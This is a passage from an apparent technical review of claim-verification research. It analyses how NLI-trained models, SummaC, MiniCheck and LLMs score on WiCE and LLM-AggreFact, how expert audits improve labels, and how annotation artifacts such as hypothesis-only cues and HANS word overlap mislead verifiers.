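Seo and colleagues also scored nine models on the examples as they first stood and again after correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous cases. All nine gained between 8 and 13 points of macro F1. The five that led on the original labels were:

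| Model | Original labels | After the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck, 7-billion-parameter version | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, trained on the outputs of the reasoning model R1 | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained in the same way | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

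MiniCheck, the only one of the five models built specifically to check claims, fell from second place to fifth. Seo and colleagues conclude that bad labels had hidden the strength of the larger models. That is plausible, but the way they chose which labels to review favors the same result. They reviewed a label only if a general-purpose language model had disagreed with it, so models that reason in a similar way were more likely to benefit. For this reason they left the four screening models out of the ranking, but close relatives remained, including o1, which comes from the same company as the screening model o3-mini.

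The models also disagreed with one another more on the ambiguous cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 gave the same verdict on 85.3% of the clear examples and 69.2% of the ambiguous ones.

### Experts alone and experts with a model's arguments

The readers in the Seo audit judged a model's reasoning instead of checking claims from scratch. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether working this way makes people more accurate at checking "deep research reports", long documents that AI systems write after searching the web. They recruited PhD students in fields such as control theory, public health and education, all of whom had published peer-reviewed work on their topic. Each student proposed six research questions, AI systems wrote reports on them, and the student chose the three reports they felt most confident checking.

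Huang and colleagues hid 143 claims with known answers among the ones to be checked. They had inserted an error into 120 of them. In one report, for example, about one bacterial cell in 1,000 carried a gene for antibiotic resistance, and the altered sentence gave the figure as one in 300. The other 23 were narrow claims that their cited sources supported. The students knew that hidden tests existed and that their full pay depended on passing them.

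Working alone, specialists judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because only 23 were sound. They caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors, depending on how many of the sound claims they judged correctly, so the result mostly shows how easily specialists overlook a small change in a plausible sentence.

The students then did three rounds of auditing. In each round, an AI agent gave a verdict on each claim with its reasons, and the student could keep or change the existing label. The agents became stronger from round to round, but the students did not know how good any of them was.

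| Stage | Hidden claims judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Students alone | 60.8% |
| After auditing the first agent | 80.4% |
| After auditing the second agent | about 86% |
| After auditing the third agent | 90.9% |

The first round is the most informative, because Huang and colleagues published how each verdict changed. The agent alone was right on about 73% of the hidden claims, and the students who audited it did better than they or the agent had done alone. The students corrected themselves on 32 of the 40 claims where they had been wrong and the agent right, and kept their verdict on 19 of the 23 where they had been right and the agent wrong. No one found the right answer on the 16 claims that both had got wrong, so the audit fixed students' mistakes only where the agent was right.

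The gain may not come entirely from the agents' arguments, because the students were returning to reports they had already studied and no comparison group took a second look without an agent's help. The study was also small, with a test set of 15 reports, which implies five students at three reports each.

These percentages aren't comparable to the WiCE baseline. A WiCE annotator has the relevant page and only needs to decide whether it supports the claim. The students had to find evidence in the scientific literature, read it, and weigh sources that might conflict, which could take hours for a hard claim. Planted errors also differ from the mistakes that Wikipedia's editors make. The direction of the change still carries over, because a model's explanation can point out a sentence that someone overlooked in a long document.

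Even experts were not perfectly consistent. About a month after the last round, the students judged the non-planted claims again, with every agent's verdict and reasons visible, and repeated their earlier decision 92.7% of the time.

### What "human level" can mean

"Human level" on WiCE could mean the accuracy of one careful reader, for which the best estimate is 92%, with an interval of 81% to 97%. A verifier that scores a few points above or below 92% therefore can't be called better or worse than such a reader. Even a verifier that beat this figure might not be reading better, because a model trained on majority labels can learn the annotators' habits, such as how strictly they treat an incomplete name.

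A majority of annotators is a more demanding standard. On WiCE, the majority is 100% accurate by definition because its votes set the gold labels, and Kamoi and colleagues did not recruit a second panel to test the first. A simple calculation suggests how much voting might help. If two readers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, they agree 82% of the time, close to the 78% agreement estimated for WiCE's workers. A majority of five such readers is right 99% of the time. Majorities of real readers do worse because the same confusing passage misleads several of them at once, and on ambiguous claims a vote only records which interpretation is more popular.

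Having a person audit a model's reasons is the most demanding standard, and results from Seo and colleagues and from Huang and colleagues suggest that it also gives the most accurate labels. These labels are poorly suited to comparing models with people, though, because they depend partly on the models' output. Auditors correct the mistakes that a model's reasons reveal, which favors the models, but mistakes that people and models share stay in the labels.

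## Entailment models tested without further training

An off-the-shelf test runs a model on a new task without first showing it any examples of that task. An early warning about how NLI-trained models would do on real claims came three years before WiCE, in *Automated Fact-Checking of Claims from Wikipedia* (Sathe, Ather and colleagues, 2020). They collected 124,821 Wikipedia sentences along with the PDF documents they cite. For 34,783 of the shorter sentences, annotators also wrote a false version. One sentence about a moth reads "The hindwings are uniform grey with a narrow marginal line", and the false version makes the wings blue and the line broad.

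A program picked the sentence in each document whose spelling was closest to the claim, and the verifier then classified that sentence as supporting or refuting the claim. The SNLI-trained model, whose design had led the field in 2016, scored 86.3% on SNLI's own test set but 58.4% on this task, where guessing would score 50%. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, reached 68.0% after training on the new data. The SNLI model's precision of 56.2% and recall of 76.3% imply that it accepted about three quarters of the true claims and 59% of the false ones.

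The ten-point difference probably overstates the harm of training on SNLI. The logistic regression model was trained on false claims by the same annotators who wrote the test set, and one of its most useful signals for spotting them was the most emotional word in the claim, which doesn't depend on the evidence. The labels are also rough. Sathe and colleagues assumed that every cited document supports its sentence, and their annotators wrote the false versions without opening the documents. In one example, the claim says a front absorbed a storm system "six hours later", but the evidence sentence says only that this happened "that day". The benchmark counted the SNLI model as wrong for not labeling the claim supported, though a strict reader might have made the same choice.

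### Scores on WiCE

WiCE allowed a better test because people had read the documents. Kamoi and colleagues tested nine combinations of model, training data and piece size on it, all with the MAX rule. RoBERTa, ALBERT and T5 are families of language models. T5-3B, with about three billion parameters, is the largest model in the table. VitaminC is the fact-checking dataset with many claims about quantities, and DocNLI is the NLI dataset with long premises.

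| Training data | Model | Piece | Claim accuracy | Claim F1 | Subclaim accuracy | Subclaim F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | RoBERTa-Large | Sentence | 31.0 | 47.3 | 66.8 | 73.3 |
| MNLI | RoBERTa-Large | Sentence | 35.8 | 46.5 | 57.9 | 71.9 |
| VitaminC | ALBERT-xLarge | Sentence | 58.9 | 49.8 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| VitaminC + MNLI | ALBERT-xLarge | Sentence | 61.5 | 52.7 | 73.0 | 77.0 |
| VitaminC + MNLI | T5-3B | Sentence | 61.7 | 48.3 | 73.4 | 77.1 |
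| ANLI | T5-3B | Sentence | 41.9 | 48.0 | 71.8 | 77.6 |
| DocNLI | T5-3B | Chunk | 62.8 | 56.4 | 74.9 | 79.7 |
| ANLI | T5-Large | Chunk | 70.7 | 61.8 | 78.3 | 80.7 |
| ANLI | T5-3B | Chunk | 75.1 | 64.3 | 79.6 | 83.4 |

The best combination, T5-3B trained on ANLI and run on chunks, got 75.1% of whole claims right, about 17 points below the human baseline. Always answering "not supported" would get 69.0% right. Seven of the nine combinations score lower than that, and T5-Large beats it by less than two points.

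As with the human baseline, accuracy and F1 together reveal how many claims of each kind a model accepted. The number of supported claims accepted is

*a* = errors × F1 / (2 × (1 − F1))

The best model made 89 errors on 358 claims, so *a* = 89 × 0.643 / (2 × 0.357), or 80. It accepted 80 of the 111 supported claims and 58 of the 247 unsupported ones. The same calculation also gives the balanced accuracy for every row.

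| Training data, model and piece | Supported claims accepted (of 111) | Unsupported claims accepted (of 247) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, RoBERTa-Large, sentence | 111 | 247 | 50.0 |
| MNLI, RoBERTa-Large, sentence | 100 | 219 | 50.7 |
| VitaminC, ALBERT-xLarge, sentence | 73 | 109 | 60.8 |
| VitaminC + MNLI, ALBERT-xLarge, sentence | 77 | 104 | 63.6 |
| VitaminC + MNLI, T5-3B, sentence | 64 | 90 | 60.6 |
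| ANLI, T5-3B, sentence | 96 | 193 | 54.2 |
| DocNLI, T5-3B, chunk | 86 | 108 | 66.9 |
| ANLI, T5-Large, chunk | 85 | 79 | 72.3 |
| ANLI, T5-3B, chunk | 80 | 58 | 74.3 |

The MNLI model did barely better than chance on whole claims. The two ANLI models run on chunks clearly learned something that carries over to WiCE, but even the better one wrongly accepted nearly a quarter of the unsupported claims.

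### Did the threshold cause the worst scores?

The SNLI model accepted all 358 claims, so its 31.0% accuracy and 47.3 F1 are what a program would get by always answering "supported" without reading the document. A poorly placed threshold could produce this result even if the model's scores contained useful information.

A fixed threshold of 0.5 is possible, but the model's subclaim scores make it unlikely. With about 120 sentences per page, an inaccurate model might well score at least one sentence in every document above 0.5. But text that establishes a whole claim also establishes each of its parts, so a model that accepted every claim at some threshold should have accepted nearly every subclaim at the same threshold. The formula above shows that this model correctly rejected about 200 of the 958 subclaims. NLI models are not perfectly consistent in this way, but 200 exceptions are a lot.

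More likely, the thresholds for claims and subclaims differed, each set to give the highest F1 on the development set. Kamoi and colleagues set thresholds this way in another test, on finding evidence sentences. A verifier with uninformative scores gets its highest F1 by accepting everything. If it accepts a random share *q* of the WiCE test claims, its precision is 31% and its recall is *q*, so its F1 is 0.62*q* / (0.31 + *q*). This is 38% when it accepts half of the claims and 47% when it accepts all of them.

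The threshold would then explain why the model's scores exactly match those of a program that accepts every claim, but not why the model is weak. A threshold high enough to reject every claim would have raised its accuracy from 31% to 69%, but the model still wouldn't have distinguished supported claims from unsupported ones.

AUROC avoids the problem because it doesn't use a threshold. On whole claims, T5-3B trained on ANLI and run on chunks has an AUROC of 80.2, compared with 79.2 for T5-Large with the same training and 72.5 for T5-3B trained on DocNLI. In about one in five pairs of a supported and an unsupported claim, even the best model gives the unsupported claim the higher score, and changing the threshold can't correct that.

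### Why single sentences fail

The clearest comparison in the tables is between the two runs of T5-3B trained on ANLI, which used the same claims and differed mainly in the size of the document pieces. When given sentences, the model accepted 86% of the supported claims and 78% of the unsupported ones. When given chunks, it accepted 72% of the supported claims and 23% of the unsupported ones.

Checking a claim against one sentence at a time causes both false rejections and false acceptances. In the development set, annotators marked more than one supporting sentence for over 90% of the claims that had any support. Some of these sentences repeat each other, but often no single sentence establishes the whole claim, so even a flawless NLI model would reject it. A verifier can accept such claims only if its threshold is low enough to let through partial matches, and then it will also accept some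 unsupported claims that partially match a sentence.

In the other direction, the problem is false alarms, in which the model accepts a piece that doesn't support the claim. If each piece causes one with probability *f*, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one among *n* pieces is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With *f* = 2% and 120 sentences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98¹²⁰, or 91%. The same page has about 1,700 tokens and fits into seven chunks, for which the chance is 1 − 0.98⁷, or 13%. To match 13% on single sentences, the model could make a false alarm only about once in 850 sentences. A 2% rate would be good on an ordinary NLI test, but it is far too high for a long page under the MAX rule.

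The independence assumption is certainly wrong in detail. The sentences of a page are about the same people and events, so a model that misreads a claim may make the same mistake on several of them. If errors came in blocks of ten sentences, the page would behave like 12 independent pieces, and the chance of a false alarm would be about 22%. If errors were perfectly correlated, it would be 2%. So with a 2% error rate per sentence, the true chance of a false alarm is between 2% and 91%. Chunks may have a higher error rate than sentences, since a longer passage has more words that could seem to match the claim. But that rate would have to reach about 29% per chunk before seven chunks produced a false alarm as often as 120 independent sentences.

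Splitting documents into short pieces lowers accuracy less on subclaims than on whole claims. With T5-3B trained on ANLI, changing from sentences to chunks raised accuracy by 33 points on whole claims and by 8 points on subclaims. This may be because a supported or partially supported subclaim needs 1.9 sentences of evidence on average, while a claim needs 3.1. Thresholds may also have contributed to the gain in accuracy on claims. F1, which such thresholds would favor, rose by 16 points on claims and 6 on subclaims.

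### How much the training data matters

The table isn't a controlled experiment on training data, because Kamoi and colleagues used previously released models where they could. ANLI appears to be the best training set and SNLI the worst, but the models differ as well. The SNLI and MNLI results come from RoBERTa, the VitaminC results partly from ALBERT, and the ANLI results only from T5.

Comparisons between versions of T5-3B are fairer. On sentences, the version trained on VitaminC and MNLI has nearly the same claim F1 as the ANLI version (48.3 and 48.0), but its balanced accuracy is about six points higher. On chunks, the ANLI version beats the DocNLI version by 7.9 points of F1. This is surprising, because DocNLI has long premises and the other datasets have short ones. Kamoi and colleagues suggest this may be because they cut off DocNLI's premises at 512 tokens during training, so the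 model may not have seen the part that decided the label.

The way WiCE was built may also have put the DocNLI model at a disadvantage, because the filter that removed easy claims was trained on DocNLI too. T5-3B is larger than the filter model but probably makes some of the same mistakes.

T5-3B has roughly four times as many parameters as T5-Large, but its F1 score on claims was only slightly higher (64.3 against 61.8), and the difference could be due to chance. Only the gap in claim accuracy between the two models was statistically significant.

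### Other ways to combine the scores

Since the MAX rule keeps one score and discards the others, a better way of combining them might help. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) tested this on machine-written news summaries in *SummaC*, two years before WiCE. Earlier attempts to catch false summaries with NLI models had gone badly, and in one the model was right 52% of the time. Laban and colleagues attributed this to length, since NLI models learn from pairs of sentences and the earlier tests gave them whole articles.

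Their remedy was to split the summary as well as the article and score every pair. One of their examples has an article of four sentences and a summary of three, the last of which is unsupported. The NLI model's entailment probabilities are:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
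| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Given the whole article and the whole summary at once, the model assigned entailment a probability of 0.91 and missed the error. SummaC-ZS, the zero-shot version of SummaC, takes the highest score in each column (0.98, 0.99 and 0.04) and averages them, which gives 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, the average would be 0.985.

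The other version, SummaC-Conv, also uses the lower scores. It counts how many scores in each column fall into each of 50 equal ranges between 0 and 1, and a small trained layer turns these counts into one number. Laban and colleagues trained the layer on 10,000 summaries, some of which a program had altered to contain errors, and left the NLI model unchanged. The layer can learn to discount a column that has only one high score.

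Both versions were tested on six sets of summaries that people had checked, with a separate threshold for each set. The figures are averages of balanced accuracy.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| MNLI-trained model, whole article at once | 61.3 |
| QuestEval, the best earlier method, which compares answers to generated questions | 69.4 |
| SummaC-ZS | 72.1 |
| SummaC-Conv | 74.4 |

Laban and colleagues also tried keeping the lowest column score instead of the average, which reduced the result from 72.1 to 68.8. The lowest score is the logical choice, since one false sentence makes a summary false, but one mistaken low score is then enough to reject a good summary, which presumably explains the drop. Replacing the maximum within each column with the average lowered the result to 62.8, since most sentences in an article have nothing to do with any given sentence of its summary.

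SummaC seems at first to contradict the finding that chunks work better than sentences. The next table shows how SummaC-ZS performed with two NLI models when the document was split into pieces of different lengths. The summary is split into sentences in every row.

| Piece of the article | Trained on MNLI | Trained on MNLI + VitaminC |
|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 57.4 | 73.1 |
| Paragraph | 65.2 | 72.6 |
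| Two sentences | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| One sentence | 70.3 | 72.1 |

The MNLI model scored 13 points higher when given the article one sentence at a time than when given the whole article. The model that had also trained on VitaminC did slightly better with the whole article. The best input length for an NLI model therefore depends on its training data.

Results also depend on the texts being checked. The articles in one of the six test sets averaged 33 sentences, about a quarter of the length of a WiCE page, and summaries often restate single sentences of an article. When Laban and colleagues split only the article into sentences and left the summary whole, the MNLI model's score fell from 70.3 to 58.7. A summary with several sentences is much like a WiCE claim with several parts, because one source sentence rarely covers all of it.

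SummaC also compares a wider range of NLI training sets, though the models again differ in more than their data. Among the larger models, the zero-shot version averaged 66.6 with SNLI, 70.9 with MNLI, 69.9 with SNLI, MNLI and ANLI together, and 72.1 with MNLI and VitaminC. SNLI again came last. Laban and colleagues attribute this to its photo captions, which have little in common with news. ANLI did not stand out as it does on WiCE.

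### The wider test on LLM-AggreFact

WiCE has 358 test claims from one source, and its builders filtered out easy cases with an NLI model, so its results alone might be misleading. *MiniCheck* tests verifiers on ten datasets, all of LLM-AggreFact as of 2024. Two of the verifiers were trained only on NLI data: T5-NLI-Mixed (11 billion parameters) on 1.7 million examples from several datasets, and FT5-ANLI-L (770 million parameters) on the 163,000 examples in ANLI. Their balanced accuracy averaged 61.0 and 61.4 respectively, compared with 75.3 for GPT-4, which received an instruction but no training examples.

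The table gives the scores for these three and for SummaC-ZS, with the datasets in order of document length.

| Dataset | Average document length in words | T5-NLI-Mixed | FT5-ANLI-L | SummaC-ZS | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCheck-GPT | 100 | 69.0 | 67.7 | 75.2 | 79.9 |
| REVEAL | 103 | 87.2 | 77.5 | 85.3 | 87.8 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 370 | 52.3 | 60.0 | 61.5 | 76.5 |
| LFQA | 380 | 61.8 | 63.0 | 77.6 | 83.1 |
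| ExpertQA | 506 | 55.6 | 52.2 | 55.2 | 59.2 |
| AggreFact-CNN | 563 | 54.6 | 51.2 | 51.1 | 66.7 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | 915 | 55.3 | 60.1 | 71.0 | 79.9 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | 922 | 59.1 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 71.4 |
| WiCE | 1,683 | 55.3 | 67.0 | 62.8 | 80.4 |
| ClaimVerify | 1,841 | 59.5 | 58.3 | 69.7 | 67.6 |
| Average | | 61.0 | 61.4 | 67.9 | 75.3 |

Both NLI-trained models had their two highest scores on the datasets with documents of about 100 words, close to the length of ANLI's passages. But FT5-ANLI-L did almost as well on WiCE (67.0) as on FactCheck-GPT (67.7). On REVEAL, whose claims average only 11 words, T5-NLI-Mixed scored about the same as GPT-4. It averaged 57 on the other eight datasets, compared with 73 for GPT-4. The poor results on WiCE therefore do not come from its filter alone, and the models also do poorly on text from outside Wikipedia.

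Document length is only part of the explanation. FT5-ANLI-L read chunks of up to 500 words, so the average document in AggreFact-XSum or LFQA fits into a single chunk and the MAX rule has no effect. The model still trailed GPT-4 by 16 points on AggreFact-XSum and 20 on LFQA. Claims in these two datasets average 25 words, more than twice as many as in REVEAL, so some of the difficulty probably comes from the claims themselves.

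A badly placed threshold doesn't explain the gap either. Fitting the threshold to each dataset raised T5-NLI-Mixed from 61.0 to 62.9 and SummaC-ZS from 67.9 to 70.4. It raised SummaC-Conv by the nine points mentioned earlier, so the trained layer that did best on news summaries depends heavily on a fitted threshold. Because most examples in the benchmark require several sentences, *MiniCheck* ran both versions of SummaC on paragraphs instead of sentences, which improved their overall performance.

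SummaC-ZS has only 60 million parameters, but it did better overall than either NLI-trained model. This may be because it was trained on VitaminC, whose claims come from fact-checking. T5-NLI-Mixed had more than 180 times as many parameters and over four times as much training data, but averaged seven points lower. On WiCE, though, FT5-ANLI-L was the best of the three at 67.0, which agrees with the good results Kamoi and colleagues found for ANLI on that dataset.

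## Experiments that isolate the causes of failure

A verifier can fail on a long page because it misses the relevant sentences, because it misjudges them, or because it learned patterns from its training data that don't hold for real claims. Scores on WiCE and LLM-AggreFact don't distinguish between these causes. Several teams have run narrower tests, each aimed at one cause, though some used other datasets and models.

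### Finding the evidence

Kamoi and colleagues tested evidence retrieval by itself. For each claim with at least partial support, T5-3B scored every sentence of the cited page and selected those above a threshold. Precision and recall here refer to sentences, not claims. As in the test of human readers, each selection was compared with the worker's selection that matched it best. The baseline was BM25, a word-matching formula common in search engines.

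| Method | Precision, claims | Recall, claims | F1, claims | F1, subclaims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 9.0 | 98.6 | 15.7 | 13.2 |
| T5-3B trained on ANLI | 27.1 | 39.2 | 24.8 | 41.9 |
| T5-3B trained on WiCE | 48.4 | 67.0 | 49.0 | 49.3 |
| T5-3B trained on ANLI, then WiCE | 61.0 | 76.9 | 62.0 | 58.5 |
| T5-3B trained on WiCE, with context | 65.0 | 81.7 | 67.4 | 58.6 |
| T5-3B trained on ANLI, then WiCE, with context | 62.5 | 77.8 | 64.8 | 56.6 |
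| People (50 claims) | 92.2 | 92.6 | 90.9 | 91.6 |

BM25 finds nearly every supporting sentence only because its best threshold also selects about ten irrelevant sentences for each useful one. The ANLI model has the same training as the best off-the-shelf verifier, yet it misses about 60% of the supporting sentences, and nearly three quarters of its selections are wrong. Even the best fine-tuned model scores more than 23 points below people.

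In the "with context" experiments, the model also received 128 tokens of the text around each sentence. A sentence that begins with "She" is evidence about a particular person only if the reader knows who she is. For the model trained on WiCE alone, context raised F1 on claims from 49.0 to 67.4. The model trained on ANLI and then WiCE gained less on claims and lost two points on subclaims. Kamoi and colleagues suspect that the change of format hurt it, because ANLI examples have no such context.

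### Why "neutral" hides partial support

People find the evidence for whole claims about as well as they find it for subclaims, but the ANLI model scores 24.8 on claims and 41.9 on subclaims. The way NLI labels are defined may explain the model's gap. For example, the sentence reporting that the 747 express replaced the Aérobus in Montreal establishes one of its claim's two facts and neither confirms nor contradicts the other. The correct NLI label for that sentence and the whole claim is therefore neutral, the same label a sentence about parking at the bus station would get. Learning these labels well doesn't teach a model to give the useful sentence a higher entailment probability than the useless one.

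WiCE training examples have a separate label for partial support, and Kamoi and colleagues used it in the retrieval score, which is

P(supported) + 0.5 × P(partially supported)

With this score, the model trained only on WiCE does about equally well on claims and subclaims (49.0 and 49.3). The difference between the two disappears, as it should if the explanation is right, but this isn't proof, because training on WiCE changes more than the labels.

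The same problem affects the final verdict when two chunks each establish half of a claim. A more sophisticated rule than MAX could not reliably fix this, because a neutral score doesn't indicate which half the chunk supports, if either. This often matters in WiCE, where about four in five development claims counted as "not supported" in two-way scoring have some support on the cited page.

### Giving the model the right sentences

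If poor retrieval causes the errors, better evidence should remove them. Kamoi and colleagues tested this with a T5-3B model trained on ANLI and then on WiCE. In one version, a retrieval model picked the seven highest-scoring sentences, and the verifier judged them together as a single premise. Seven sentences are enough for 98% of the development claims. In another version, called *oracle retrieval*, the verifier received the sentences annotators had marked.

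| Evidence for the verifier | Claim F1 | Claim accuracy | Subclaim F1 | Subclaim accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chunks, MAX rule | 72.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 | 85.0 |
| Seven retrieved sentences | 71.1 | 79.3 | 86.6 | 84.2 |
| Seven sentences retrieved with context | 72.9 | 79.9 | 88.4 | 87.0 |
| Annotators' sentences (oracle) | 78.0 | 84.4 | 88.7 | 87.7 |
| People | 83.3 | 92.0 | 94.4 | 94.4 |

On whole claims, giving models the evidence sentences that annotators selected closed 53% of the gap with human performance in F1 and 41% in accuracy, but on subclaims it closed only 20% and 29%. The seven sentences retrieved with context worked almost as well on subclaims as the annotators' selection, so most of the remaining errors on single facts come from misjudging the evidence or from debatable labels.

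The F1 and accuracy figures also show which verdicts changed. With the MAX rule, the model accepted 97 of the 111 supported claims and 61 of the 247 unsupported ones. With oracle evidence, it accepted 99 and 44, so almost all of the gain came from rejecting more unsupported claims. This is a little surprising, because the obvious benefit of oracle evidence is that it brings together supporting sentences that the MAX rule leaves in separate chunks. That should prevent wrong rejections, but they made up only 14 of the 75 errors with the MAX rule.

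The design of the oracle test may account for some of the improvement. Kamoi and colleagues put the marked sentences into a chunk and added random sentences from the same page, up to at most 256 tokens, so that the length of the evidence would not reveal the label. Claims without any support had no marked sentences, so they got ordinary chunks. Every claim was scored on three chunks, so that claims with several sets of marked sentences would not get extra chances. But an average page has about seven chunks, so the ordinary run gave unsupported claims more than twice as many chances to be wrongly judged supported as the oracle test did.

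A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the 61 false acceptances in the ordinary run came from independent errors over seven chunks. With three chunks, the expected share of false acceptances would be

1 − (1 − 61/247)^(3/7) ≈ 11%

or about 28 claims. The oracle run had 44. Fewer chunks alone could therefore have produced a larger drop than the one that occurred. But errors on the same page are not independent, and most of these claims are partially supported, so their oracle chunks contain the very sentences that make them look convincing. A run with three randomly chosen ordinary chunks per claim would have separated the two effects. Without one, 78.0 is probably a generous estimate of what perfect retrieval would achieve.

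Oracle evidence helped a model trained only on NLI data much less. Kamoi and colleagues tested T5-3B trained on ANLI on the first 100 claims of the oracle set, where it had an accuracy of 74.0 and an F1 of 61.8. On the full test set, with ordinary chunks, it scored 75.1 and 64.3. The samples differ, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed, but there is no sign of a large one. The version also trained on WiCE reached an accuracy of 88.0 on the same claims and sentences. The two models' scores imply that between 21 and 33 of these 100 claims were supported, so rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy between 67 and 79. On 100 subclaims, the ANLI model had an accuracy of 85.0, up from 79.6 on the full set, so the right sentences may help it when there is only one fact to check.

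### Cues in the hypothesis alone

An NLI model should need both the premise and the hypothesis to choose a label. Researchers can test whether a dataset requires both by training a model on the hypotheses alone. If it does, and the three labels are about equally common, the model should be right about a third of the time.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, did this with a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly and about 53% of MNLI's. The cues came from the shortcuts that crowd workers took when they had to invent three sentences quickly:

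- For entailment they replaced specific words with general ones, so "animal", "outdoors" and "instrument" point to that label.
- For neutral they added a plausible detail, often a purpose or a cause. Words such as "tall", "sad" and "because" are typical.
- For contradiction they used negation ("nobody", "never") or something incompatible with most photos, such as sleeping.

The instructions may have encouraged this. In their example about two dogs in a field, the entailed sentence mentions "animals outdoors" and the neutral one adds "to catch a stick". Length is also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens, while 60% of the entailed ones have 7 or fewer.

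Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, found the same thing on six of ten datasets, where a neural model that saw only the hypothesis beat always choosing the most common label. The largest gain was on SNLI (69.0% against 34.3%). The model showed no gain on the other four datasets, which were smaller and had not been built by asking people to write a hypothesis for a given label. However, Poliak and colleagues found no consistent pattern across ways of building datasets, and some datasets with automatically produced hypotheses also had strong cues to the label.

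Full models don't necessarily use the cues in the data. To test whether they do, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "easy" examples, which the classifier got right without the premise, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. The hard examples may be harder for other reasons, such as bad labels, so the drop may overstate how much the models depend on cues. The models scored well above chance on the hard examples, so they had learned more than the cues.

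The best off-the-shelf model on WiCE was trained on ANLI, a dataset whose writers had to fool a strong model. Nie and colleagues also ran the hypothesis-only test on ANLI. The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa trained on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI together.

| Test set | Premise and hypothesis | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 92.6 | 71.4 |
| MNLI | 91.0 | 60.2 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 73.8 | 49.7 |
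| ANLI, round 2 | 48.9 | 46.3 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 44.4 | 42.8 |

Cues in the hypothesis are much weaker in ANLI. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MNLI scored between 29% and 33% on the three ANLI rounds, no better than guessing, so the cues from the older datasets don't help there. But in rounds 2 and 3, the model that also saw the premise scored barely higher, which Nie and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the test examples.

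It's harder to tell how these cues affect a verifier on WiCE, because Kamoi and colleagues report no claim-only baseline. The cues clearly don't explain everything, since the ANLI model's balanced accuracy rose by 20 points when it received chunks instead of sentences. A model that ignored the document would score a claim the same either way. The length cue could still do some harm, because a model that treats long hypotheses as neutral would tend to reject a 27-token claim more often than its 12-token subclaims, whatever the page contains.

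Switching to other data does not necessarily remove such cues. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, a 2026 paper on fact-checking datasets, cites earlier work in which models that saw only the FEVER claims were competitive with models that also read the evidence. NLI data written by language models seems to contain similar cues. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a BERT model trained only on SNLI hypotheses correctly labeled 72% of SNLI's test hypotheses and 88% of hypotheses written by GPT-4.

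### Shared words as a substitute for meaning

A model can also read both texts and still take a shortcut. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that NLI models accept any hypothesis whose words all occur in the premise. "The doctor was paid by the actor" has all the words of "The doctor paid the actor", but it doesn't entail it. The shortcut usually works in training. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI examples that fit it and 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, so a model could learn that exception and otherwise keep the shortcut.

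To test this, they built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. The pairs fall into three groups, depending on whether the hypothesis merely reuses words of the premise, is an unbroken stretch of it, or is a complete grammatical unit within it. BERT, then one of the strongest language models, scored 84% on MNLI after training on it. The table shows its accuracy on HANS, where guessing would score 50%.

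| How the hypothesis relates to the premise | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same words in another order | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken stretch of the premise | 99% | 4% |
| Complete grammatical unit | 98% | 16% |

BERT got every pair wrong in which the subject and object had swapped places. Unlike BERT, Mechanical Turk workers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

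The failures seem to come mostly from the training data, since BERT can distinguish subjects from objects in other tests. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI, BERT's accuracy rounded to 100% on every part of HANS. Some of this gain probably came from memorizing the templates. On a separate set of comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", the extra examples raised accuracy on the non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Other remedies also work only partly. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on discovering shortcuts in text classifiers, reports that BERT gets 9.5% of HANS's non-entailed word-overlap pairs right after ordinary MNLI training and 54.3% after the best remedy tested. The second figure is close to chance and varied widely between training runs.

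Reliance on word overlap can explain why a model trained on MNLI does badly on WiCE, where the amount of shared wording hardly differs between supported and unsupported claims. But HANS examples rearrange words that are all present, while Wikipedia editors tend to add a detail that the page lacks. An overlap rule would often catch an added detail because it introduces new words. The rule would do worse on supported claims that paraphrase the page or require an inference, and it would become less reliable with longer chunks, where more of the claim's words turn up by coincidence. The HANS results are also weak evidence about T5-3B trained on ANLI, because McCoy and colleagues tested only smaller models trained on MNLI.

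### Evidence about something else

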